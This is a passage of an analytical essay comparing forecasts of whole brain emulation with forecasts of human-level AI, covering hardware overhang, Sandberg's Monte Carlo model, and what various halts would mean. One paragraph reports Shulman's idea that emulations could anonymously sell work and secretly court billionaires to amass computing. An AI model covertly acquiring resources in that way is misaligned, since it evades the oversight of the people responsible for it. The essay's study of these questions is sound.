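Other kinds of human-level AI can use matrix arithmetic, so they get much more computing from the same chips. If Carlsmith is right that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match a person's intellectual abilities, one H100 at its peak speed could run such a system for $2 an hour. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of his main range, it would take 100 chips and cost $200 an hour, the same as the professional. AI Impacts was less confident in 2017. It estimated the brain's computing at 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and gave a 30% chance that hardware was already as cheap as a person earning $100 an hour and a further 45% chance that it would become so before 2040. At $2 an hour per chip, $100 an hour now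 rents about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s of matrix arithmetic, well inside AI Impacts' range for the brain.

Enough hardware probably already exists to run many copies of human-level AI of this kind, even though developers can't get as many chips as they want for creating it. Most of the existing chips were bought to train and serve language models, and their owners could switch them to a better system within weeks.

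## How would scarce or plentiful hardware change what happens?

Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, lists three technologies needed to emulate a human brain: fast parallel computers, scanners that can read a brain in fine detail, and good enough models of how each type of brain cell turns its inputs into outputs. Emulation becomes possible only when the last of these matures. Which one comes last also largely determines how suddenly emulations arrive, how much warning outsiders get, and who profits.

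### Which technology comes last?

If the scans and cell models are ready before computers are powerful enough, the first human emulation will run on the largest machine anyone can afford. It may run slower than a living brain and will cost far too much to do a person's job. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, expects plenty of warning in this case, because researchers would already have emulated smaller animals and would be waiting only for bigger computers.

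It could take decades after the first emulation for emulations to become cheap enough to compete with human workers. Sandberg guesses that this begins when an emulation runs on about $1 million of hardware. If the first one needs a $1 billion machine, the price has to fall 1,000-fold, which is ten halvings. That takes 20 years if the price of computing halves every two years, and 26 years if computing per dollar improves by 30% a year. Governments and the largest companies would benefit first, but everyone else could see the price falling and prepare.

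Competition might also keep the leader's advantage small. *Emulations Go Foom* (Hanson, 2008) imagines a race in which no investor spends a trillion dollars on a 1% chance of success, but dozens of groups try once an attempt costs less than a billion. Most fail within a decade, and the others learn from their mistakes. When one group succeeds, even with a very expensive emulation, the news attracts enormous investment. Hanson doubts that there are many ways to build an emulation, so he doesn't see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

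If scanning is the last technology to be ready, the computers and cell models will already exist when the first brain is scanned. Sandberg points out that a few brains might then serve as templates for a great many emulations. Hanson expects firms to scan the cleverest and most conscientious people, and suggests that copies of a few hundred people could make up most of a population of trillions of emulations. Those people, or whoever owned their scans, would gain the most. Outsiders would probably notice the preparations, because scanning would take tens of thousands of microscopes, which are hard to hide. Even so, the number of emulations could jump as soon as the first good scan was finished.

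The change is most abrupt if cell models come last. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) describes a world where computers are as powerful as the brain but nobody can program them to think like a person. Neuroscientists then find a good enough model of the brain's small parts, and programmers can move a whole mind to a computer without understanding how it works, much as they move old software to a new machine. A single discovery about synapses might then let people run many minds from stored scans on existing computers. Sandberg warns that this could happen after the field had seemed stuck for so long that nobody was watching it. The discoverers and the owners of the scans and computers would gain most.

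For human brains, though, this case requires a scan made before the cell models worked. A scan would cost something like $100 billion, and few would pay that until the models had succeeded in a mouse. The scan must also have recorded everything the models need. If they depended on a receptor that nobody had labelled, researchers would have to scan another brain. Unless scanning became much cheaper first, a breakthrough in cell models would probably start a race to scan people rather than immediately produce human minds.

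Some attempts along the way would probably fail, too. Hanson expected most early uploads to go mad or attempt suicide, because the models would get details such as the hormonal control of emotion slightly wrong. These failures would be disturbing, but they would also be clear signs that the field was making progress.

### How a delay multiplies the copies

Imagine a project with $1 billion to spend on computers, in a year when that buys just enough to run one human emulation. If the software is ready, the project runs one copy. If the software is ten years late and the price of computing halves every two years, the price halves five times, and the same money runs 2⁵ = 32 copies. In general, a delay of D years multiplies the number of copies by

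2^(D/H),

where H is the time in years that the price takes to halve.

| Time for the price to halve | Copies after 5 years | Copies after 10 years | Copies after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 2.6 years (AI chips' recent rate) | 4 | 14 | 190 |
| 5 years | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The number of copies is very sensitive to the halving time. With a 20-year delay, the fastest rate in the table gives 64 times as many copies as the slowest. A 10-year delay at the slowest rate gives only four copies, too few to transform an economy. If the project's budget also grew during the delay, the number of copies would rise in proportion.

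### Emulations that improve emulations

Shulman and Sandberg argued in 2010 that plentiful hardware would make the transition more abrupt. One reason is that emulated researchers could work on making emulations better and cheaper. Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a reply to Hanson written on the same day, sets this out with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent improving the design. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing the project has. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run, and it rises as s rises. Knowledge then grows at the rate

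ds/dt = h × e(s).

If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and with ten times the hardware it doubles ten times as often. If e rises more slowly than s, each doubling takes longer than the last, but a larger h still shortens them all.

Suppose a project has already used 10,000 researcher-years. With 800 emulated researchers working at human speed, it would take 12.5 years to add another 10,000, even if efficiency didn't improve. With 100,000, it would take about five weeks.

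Doubling research effort may not double efficiency, since some experiments must be done in sequence. Hanson expected the cost of an emulation to fall easily by several factors of ten, but further savings to be hard to find. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that saving so much would require understanding the software well enough to write an AI from scratch. He added that anyone who could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them mad could also make them more intelligent. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than they needed.

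The 14,000-fold gap between the detailed model and Carlsmith's estimate gives Hanson's view some support. But researchers would have closed part of that gap through ordinary programming before they ran the first human emulation.

Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about who would benefit. Shulman thought a government could build a workforce with shared aims by copying a few loyal experts millions of times and regularly restoring them from saved versions. Hanson answered that twins fight, ideologues split into factions, and companies leak information. He saw emulation as another cost-saving technology that rivals would soon adopt. Even if Hanson is right about leaks, hardware affects how much a lead matters. A year's lead means little to a project with a handful of costly emulations, but 100,000 emulated researchers could do ten times as much work in that year as it took to create them.

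### Sandberg's model of the race

Sandberg tried to estimate how likely each order of arrival is. His 2014 Monte Carlo model draws the unknown quantities at random for each of 100,000 scenarios, then counts the outcomes.

1. Draw the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, and calculate the computing required.
2. Draw a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely.
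3. Draw a future for computing prices by fitting an S-shaped curve, which eventually flattens, to a random sample of past data. The curve gives the date when the budget buys enough computing.
4. Draw a date within the next 30 years when serious work on scanning begins. Success typically follows about ten years later, with a standard deviation of ten years.
5. Draw the time neuroscientists need to turn scans into working models. It runs from the same starting date but has a standard deviation of 30 years.
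6. Take the latest of the three dates as the arrival of human emulation.

He repeated the exercise with different price data, from the economist William Nordhaus, and with a simple exponential curve that never flattens.

| | Main version | Nordhaus data | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrival dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
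| Computing last | 56% | 32% | usually |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | rarely |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | rarely |
| Computing never good enough | 20% | 51% | none |

Sandberg measured the hardware overhang by the number of emulations that $1 million could run on the day the first one became possible. When computing is the last requirement to be met, the number is always between 0.001 and 1, because the project has just spent its whole budget on one copy. When scanning or neuroscience is last, the most common results are below 1,000 copies, but a quarter of outcomes are at least several billion, and a tenth are at least 10¹⁶.

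Sandberg questioned how seriously to take these extremes. They occur when an emulation needs little computing and the neuroscience arrives after a long period of rapid hardware progress. In the main version, 90% of the forecasts for computing per dollar in 2100 fall in a range that spans 37 orders of magnitude. The largest overhangs therefore reflect how little the past data constrain such a distant forecast.

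The percentages for what comes last depend just as heavily on the inputs, most of which are Sandberg's own guesses. Changing the price data alone made neuroscience the most common bottleneck. The $1 billion ceiling on budgets also looks low now that the world spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres. If prices halved every two years, a project with $100 billion could afford a given computer about 13 years earlier, so computing would come last less often. Sandberg also left out memory, assuming there would be enough of it many years before there was enough processing power. The opposite has happened, which makes computing more likely to come last.

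### Getting the chips, and running them faster

Running 800 human emulations would take all the AI chips in use at the end of 2025, and their owners need them for other work. A project with 1% of those chips could run eight.

Shulman suggested several ways to get the rest. A government could hand over much of its country's server capacity, either to its own project or to a private one it had seized. A company could have its emulations write music, games and books, sell them anonymously online, and spend the income on computing. It could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives. A government could probably act fastest, but an order to empty a country's data centres would be hard to conceal. A company that bought chips on the open market would push up their price, as AI developers did in the spring of 2026.

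Electricity is another limit. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so the 20,000 running one emulation would use up to 14 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain. Eight hundred emulations would need about 11 gigawatts, not counting cooling. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, the first emulation uses much more power than a brain, and in a few it uses more than the world's electricity production in 2010.

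Spare hardware also does little to make each emulation think faster. According to the 2026 calculation, an emulation on present clusters could run at most about five times as fast as a human. Hanson, by contrast, assumed in 2012 that the cost of an emulation would rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to ten million times human speed. In one of his examples, a firm with 341 employees replaces its top 21 managers with one who runs 21 times as fast, which removes the need for meetings among them. Shulman similarly imagined emulated researchers working a thousand or a million times faster than people.

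Adding chips can even lower an emulation's maximum speed, because signals between them have further to travel. Light takes a third of a microsecond to cross a 100-metre hall. At a million times human speed, a step of 0.1 milliseconds would have to finish in 0.1 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel three centimetres. In a 1994 essay, Hanson avoided the problem by imagining tiny mechanical computers, small enough to fit a brain running 260 times as fast as ours into a body seven millimetres tall. A surplus of ordinary chips would let more copies run, but wouldn't make the hardware that compact. Research that takes one person ten years, with each step depending on the last, would still take an emulation at least two years.

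These limits would slow the change, but it would still be fast by historical standards. In *What if Cheap Emulations?* (2023), a talk about his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggested that the age of emulations might begin in the next century, after a transition lasting less than a decade.

### Would a fly or a mouse give warning?

A fly emulation that passed demanding tests would be an early warning, and a mouse emulation would be a much more serious one. If the dates Schons hopes for are right, a human emulation would come about a decade after a mouse one.

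If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, the gap between the first mouse emulation and the first human one might be shorter, because the missing rules of plasticity, once found, might work for both. Researchers would probably still finish a mouse first, because its brain is much cheaper to scan. If nobody had scanned a human brain by then, scanning one would take years.

Success with a mouse would also attract money from investors and governments to build scanners, which would leave less time to write laws after the warning. Imaging a human brain with 30,000 electron microscopes would take ten years, but a government could, in principle, buy 100,000 and have the images in three.

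A warning is also useful only if people believe it. Eon's "uploaded" fly drew wide attention, though it was much less than an emulation. After several such claims, officials might ignore a real success or start a race because of a false one. Agreed tests, such as a blind trial of whether an emulated animal remembers its training, would help prevent both mistakes.

### Hardware as a research tool

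Cheap computing would help researchers long before they had a finished emulation. Suppose modellers want to know which of 50 biological features a mouse emulation can do without. They would need 50 runs to delete each feature alone and another 1,225 to delete every pair, in case two features do the same job. If each run simulates an hour of the mouse's life and costs $56, all 1,275 would cost about $71,000. The same tests on a human emulation would cost $51 million at today's price. With scarce hardware, modellers would have to guess which pairs to test.

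Computing could even replace some experiments on plasticity. A million simulations of the molecules in a synapse would now cost between $20 billion and $2 trillion. If computing became 100 times cheaper, that would fall to between $200 million and $20 billion, and a large research programme could afford the low end of that range. Computing would become that cheap in about 18 years if the amount a dollar buys grew by 30% a year.

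If cheap computers speed up the neuroscience in this way, the software can't fall as far behind the hardware as Sandberg's model allows. He drew the two dates separately, so none of his scenarios has neuroscience advancing faster because computing is cheap. Including this link would probably remove some of his largest overhangs.

But more computing can't replace missing measurements. Suppose two neurons always fire together and both excite a third, and recordings show that their combined effect on it is 10 units. The individual strengths could be 3 and 7, or 9 and 1, and a model with either pair would match the recordings perfectly. A faster computer would find more pairs that fit, but computing alone couldn't identify the right one. An experimenter could identify it by silencing the first neuron and measuring the remaining effect, which would be 7 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

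A brain has trillions of such unknowns. Molecular simulations have the same limitation, because they need the amount of each molecule in a real synapse and the rates at which those molecules react. Computers can help researchers choose the most informative experiments and learn more from the results, but someone still has to do the experiments.

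## Would emulation arrive before human-level AI built by other means?

Researchers have to do those experiments before they can emulate a human brain, and other kinds of AI will keep improving in the meantime. If one of those other kinds reaches human level first, people may still emulate brains later, but emulation won't have been the route to human-level AI.

### When do researchers expect emulations?

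In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) described four scenarios. They thought the most likely was one in which human brain emulation exists by 2063. They were least sure whether engineers would develop tiny probes to collect data inside living brains and whether the culture around the technology would be cooperative or competitive. The table lists their date alongside other forecasts.

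| Forecast | Made in | Brain | Date | Conditions and margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Human | Before 2050 | Considers only computing; assumes electrical models of neurons are detailed enough |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Small mammal | 10 to 20 years before a human | As above |
| Eth and colleagues | 2013 | Human | By 2063 | Likeliest of four scenarios |
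| Sandberg | 2014 | Human | 2064 (median) | Assumes emulation arrives at all; 2.4% chance before 2040 |
| Collins | 2018 | Insect | By 2038 | "Could be" achievable by then |
| Eon Systems | March 2026 | Mouse | By March 2028 | A company's plan |
| Schons | 2026 | Fly or larval zebrafish | 2029 to 2034 | Probably about $100 million |
| Schons | 2026 | Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion; could cost ten times as much and take ten more years |
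| Schons | 2026 | Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars, perhaps ten times more; could take 20 to 50 more years |

Schons calls his budgets and timelines optimistic, and his mouse and human dates each assume that the smaller emulation succeeds first. His margins allow only for later dates and higher costs. If a human emulation took the full 50 extra years he allows, it would arrive in the late 2090s. His human budget also looks low compared with his own estimate of about $100 billion for the first human wiring map. The two figures are consistent only if scanning becomes much cheaper by the 2040s.

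The Allen Institute also estimates three to eight years for emulating a fly or zebrafish brain and "a few decades" for a human one. It was describing the report that Schons led, which one of the institute's researchers co-authored, so this isn't independent support.

Eon's plan, which The Decoder reported, is much harder to believe. The BRAIN CONNECTS programme aims to have scanned about a thirtieth of a mouse's brain by 2028. Eon would have to scan faster than that programme, guess most of the wiring, or use the word "emulation" as loosely as it used "uploaded" to describe its fly.

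Sandberg and Bostrom's dates are the earliest years in which $1 million would buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain at each level of detail. They extrapolated the dates from two trends, one for supercomputers and a slower one for ordinary computers.

| Level of detail | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical models with compartments | 2033 | 2068 |
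| Compartments with chemical concentrations | 2044 | 2087 |

A budget of $1 billion would bring these dates forward by about 11 years on the faster trend and 19 on the slower. Emulating a mouse instead of a human would bring them forward by about as much again, since they estimated that a mouse has 0.1% of a human's synapses. The first date has already passed, and the faster trend has clearly not held. They thought an emulation using spiking neurons would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which would take about 15,000 H100s today, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

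Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, complained more generally that most forecasts consider only some of the technologies an emulation needs. The ones they leave out may be the slowest. Suppose each necessary technology independently has an 80% chance of being ready by 2048. The chance that all of them are ready is 51% if there are three, but only 11% if there are ten.

Sandberg's model covers more of the technologies, but its early dates depend on which price data he used. The chance of an emulation before 2040 rises from 2.4% to 10% when he uses the Nordhaus data. In *Computing cost floor soon*, Hanson objected to the assumption that computing costs will soon reach a floor. His objection is reasonable, but removing the floor doesn't necessarily make emulation arrive sooner. Sandberg's version with a simple exponential curve has no floor, and its median date is 2115.

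### How did earlier forecasts turn out?

Moravec expected cheap machines with the brain's computing power in the 2020s. He was about right by his own estimate of that power, 10¹⁴ instructions per second, which a single H100 comes close to. His forecasts for robots were less accurate. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he expected them to reach the level of a lizard around 2010, a mouse around 2020, a monkey around 2030 and a human around 2040. No robot had a mouse's all-round competence in 2020, but within a few years language models were doing intellectual work that he had not expected until the human stage.

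In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected researchers to have reverse-engineered the human brain well enough by the mid-2020s to build software models of human intelligence. He thought uploading would follow by the end of the 2030s. The first date has passed without an accurate model of even a mouse's brain. His forecast that a computer would pass for a person in conversation by 2029 has held up much better, but today's conversational programs draw very little on models of the brain.

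Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project, told a conference in Oxford in 2009 that a human brain could be built in ten years. The Human Brain Project, which he helped to start, ran from 2013 to 2023 without building one. Blue Brain's model of part of a rat's cortex had about one neuron for every 20,000 in a human brain. The Fudan team simulated 86 billion neurons a few years after Markram's predicted date, but the wiring was mostly random and the simulation was far from the working brain he had described.

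Bostrom's guess in 1998 that neuroscience might supply the missing knowledge in about fifteen years also proved too early. These four forecasters were all enthusiasts, so we can't infer from their record how wrong the next forecast will be. Still, they did better on hardware than on neuroscience, where their errors were all on the early side. Markram predicted ten years, and seventeen have already passed without success. If Schons's 22 years to a human emulation stretched by the same proportion, the emulation would arrive in about 2063, close to the dates given by Sandberg and by Eth and colleagues.

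### When do forecasters expect human-level AI?

Forecasts of human-level AI differ by about twenty years, partly because forecasters define it differently. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed an expert panel and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The July 2026 question list on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, covers two different systems.

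| Forecasters | What counts | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a conversation test, does well on a school mathematics exam and a language puzzle, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that fools judges for two hours, answers expert exam questions, writes programs, and controls a robot that assembles a model car | October 2032 |
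| Superforecasters | AI that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | As above | 2050 |

The last two dates assume that such an AI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by then that it exists.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project mainly forecast when an AI will be able to do all the programming at an AI company. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The research organisation METR measures this length by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes about half of tasks that take at least 16 hours. A working year of 2,000 hours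 is about seven doublings from 16 hours, so the trend would reach it in the second half of 2028. Even then, the system might fail half the time, and METR's tasks are mostly about software.

By late 2026, AI systems can do some intellectual work better than nearly anyone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It also scored 62.7% in the ARC Prize Foundation's standard test on unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, where the best score six months earlier was about 0.5% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). AI systems do less well at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering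 themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

The Forecasting Research Institute has warned that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating AI progress. Its definition is also so demanding that an emulation of one capable person wouldn't meet it, because nobody outperforms 90% of professionals in every occupation. If human-level AI only has to match one capable person, these forecasters would presumably expect it before 2050. By contrast, an AI could meet every condition for Metaculus's "weakly general AI" without being able to do most people's jobs.

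AI specialists have long disagreed about whether emulation will contribute to human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey from the early 2010s in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most. None of the respondents among the 100 most-cited AI authors chose brain emulation, but 46% of those from conferences on artificial general intelligence did.

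### How quickly could AI finish the work?

If human-level AI comes first, it could help to emulate brains. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, gives the fullest estimate of how long that would take. Its author, who also made the estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s per human emulation, expects human-level AI built by other means within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. He or she then assumes that superintelligent AI makes all digital work essentially free, including proofreading, image analysis and the design of experiments. The remaining work is mostly in the laboratory, and each step depends on the one before it.

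| Step | Time | Why it can't go faster |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons and synapses change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Emulate a mouse and check its behaviour | 2 to 4 months | Each new scan takes weeks |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |
| Total | 7 to 20 months | |

The memo estimates a total of about six months at the most optimistic and, more realistically, more than a year. The shortest times allow for almost no mistakes. If each attempt at a mouse took two months and had a one-in-four chance of working, the project would need four attempts on average, or eight months. A careful team might also want to emulate a monkey before cutting up a human brain, since it couldn't go back afterward to label a molecule it had missed.

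Speed also requires a lot of equipment. The author estimates that scanning a human brain in a year would take 16,000 microscopes, so a three-month scan would take 64,000. The estimate assumes microscopes that are as fast as ExA-SPIM and can also resolve every axon, and nobody has built such a microscope. Factories could make them while other teams work on the neurons and the mouse, but production would have to start before anyone knew which molecules the scan must record.

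Schons is much less optimistic about what AI can do for emulation. He expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but the work has dozens of interdependent stages, many of which involve handling tissue. Much of the skill comes from years of hands-on training, the equipment is expensive, and research on human brain tissue raises ethical questions.

A simple formula shows how much these views differ. Suppose a project would take T₀ years without further help from AI, that laboratory work accounts for a share q of that time, and that AI does everything else k times faster. The project then takes

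T = T₀ × (q + (1 − q)/k) years.

Schons's date for a human emulation is about 22 years away, so T₀ = 22.

| Laboratory work's share of the time | AI does the rest 10 times faster | AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 years | 11 years |
| 25% | 7 years | 5.5 years |
| 10% | 4 years | 2.2 years |

Emulation could be finished in one year only if laboratory work that AI can't speed up accounted for less than 5% of the 22 years. That is conceivable, because much of the time between now and the 2040s would go on raising money, training people and waiting for results that turn out to be useless, and a project with $10 billion could run thousands of experiments side by side. But the memo's short total depends on both superintelligent AI and a crash programme. If AI only matched a good neuroscientist, emulation might arrive several years after it.

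The author also doubts that Schons has a complete emulation in mind, and reads his forecast as describing a model with fixed synapses that can't learn. This seems to be a misreading, because Schons says a viable emulation must include wiring that changes with activity. If anything, that requirement makes his forecast of the late 2040s bolder, because plasticity is the part of the problem that researchers understand least.

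### What would give emulation more time?

The most obvious way to speed up brain emulation is to spend more money on it. The memo puts current spending in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so on a naive estimate an extra $1 billion might produce a decade or more of progress. It would achieve much less if it arrived all at once, because the field is small, and training more people and building laboratories takes years. The author expects almost no benefit from such spending if human-level AI is less than five years away.

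The sums involved are small for the AI industry. The world spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, enough to pay for Schons's human map every five weeks or so. If investors decided that emulation was the better bet, they could probably make it arrive years sooner. They have had little reason to, because AI companies can sell each new system while they build the next, whereas a half-finished emulation has few customers.

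Emulation research could also speed up human-level AI built by other means, which is why some opponents consider partial success worse than failure. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* counts solving anything between 5% and 95% of the problem as partial success, and a well-funded project would spend most of its time in that range. If the argument is right, more funding would make both emulation and other human-level AI arrive sooner, though neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, which suggests that the effect on other AI would be small.

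A halt to other AI would help emulation more directly, but how much it helped would depend on when it began. If governments stopped AI development now, researchers would have to emulate a human brain mostly with existing tools, and on Schons's dates the halt would have to last 22 years. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting that long. If the halt began after AI could do most of the digital work, and governments still allowed the use of AI in neuroscience, emulation might need only a year or two. By comparison, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

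The memo considers the second kind of halt and asks whether starting emulation research early would help. Suppose the halt has a chance h of collapsing each month and an emulation takes T months. Finishing Δ months sooner then raises the chance of beating the collapse by about

h × Δ × e^(−hT).

The gain in the chance of success is largest when h = 1/T, that is, when the halt lasts on average as long as the emulation takes. The author estimates that spending $100 million before human-level AI arrives would save 0.3 months out of 12, which even in this best case raises the chance of success by only 0.9 percentage points.

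The estimate of 0.3 months may be too low, particularly if human-level AI is far off. The memo assumes that if such AI is 20 years away, the field will spend $3 billion before then and shorten the final stretch by only three months. But $3 billion is three times Schons's budget for a mouse emulation. If that money produced an emulated mouse that could learn, most of the first two steps in the memo's schedule would already be done.

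A stall in other AI would have much the same effect as a halt, without needing enforcement. Koene's case for starting emulation now depends on this possibility. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also allows for something like a stall, since its 80% chance of human-level AI before 2100 leaves a 20% chance that it comes later or never.

### Which dates would put emulation first?

The next table compares three dates for human emulation with three possibilities for AI built by other means. The emulation dates assume no help from human-level AI. They are the date Schons hopes for, Sandberg's median, and the late end of Schons's range.

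| | Other AI in 2032 | Other AI in 2050 | Other AI after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation in 2048 | AI first by 16 years | Emulation first by 2 years | Emulation first |
| Emulation in 2064 | AI first by 32 years | AI first by 14 years | Emulation first |
| Emulation in 2098 | AI first by 66 years | AI first by 48 years | Emulation first |

The actual gap would probably be much shorter if AI came first, because AI could then help finish the emulation. If human-level AI arrived in 2032 and the memo is right about what follows, the first human emulation might exist by 2034.

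The memo describes the dates for emulation and for other AI as having "essentially no overlap". That is true of its author's forecast and of Metaculus's, but not of the Forecasting Research Institute's. The institute's experts expect human-level AI in 2050 and Schons expects emulation in the late 2040s, so someone who accepts both dates should expect the two to arrive at about the same time. But Schons's date is optimistic and the institute's definition of human-level AI is strict, and correcting for either would make other AI more likely to arrive first.

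Interpolating between the published figures for the main version of Sandberg's model gives about a 20% chance of emulation by 2050, assuming it ever arrives. In a fifth of his scenarios it never does, which lowers the chance to 16%. The same calculation with the Nordhaus data gives 15%. So if other AI reaches human level in 2050, emulation has perhaps a one-in-six chance of arriving first. If other AI reaches human level in 2032, the chance is close to zero. These odds are rough because they depend on all the guesses in Sandberg's model. For emulation to be more likely than not to arrive first, its chance would have to be just over three times as high if other AI arrives in 2050, and many times higher if it arrives in 2032.

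Using an emulated mouse brain to help design human-level AI has a better chance of coming first than emulating a person, because it can begin sooner. If an emulated mouse existed by 2035 and human-level AI built by other means took until 2050, researchers would have 15 years to study the mouse's cortex and apply what they learned to AI. Even with the emulation, they would still have to figure out how the cortex works. If human-level AI arrives in 2032, as Metaculus's forecasters predict, there will probably be no emulated mouse to study in time, and the most advanced emulation may be of a fly or a larval fish.
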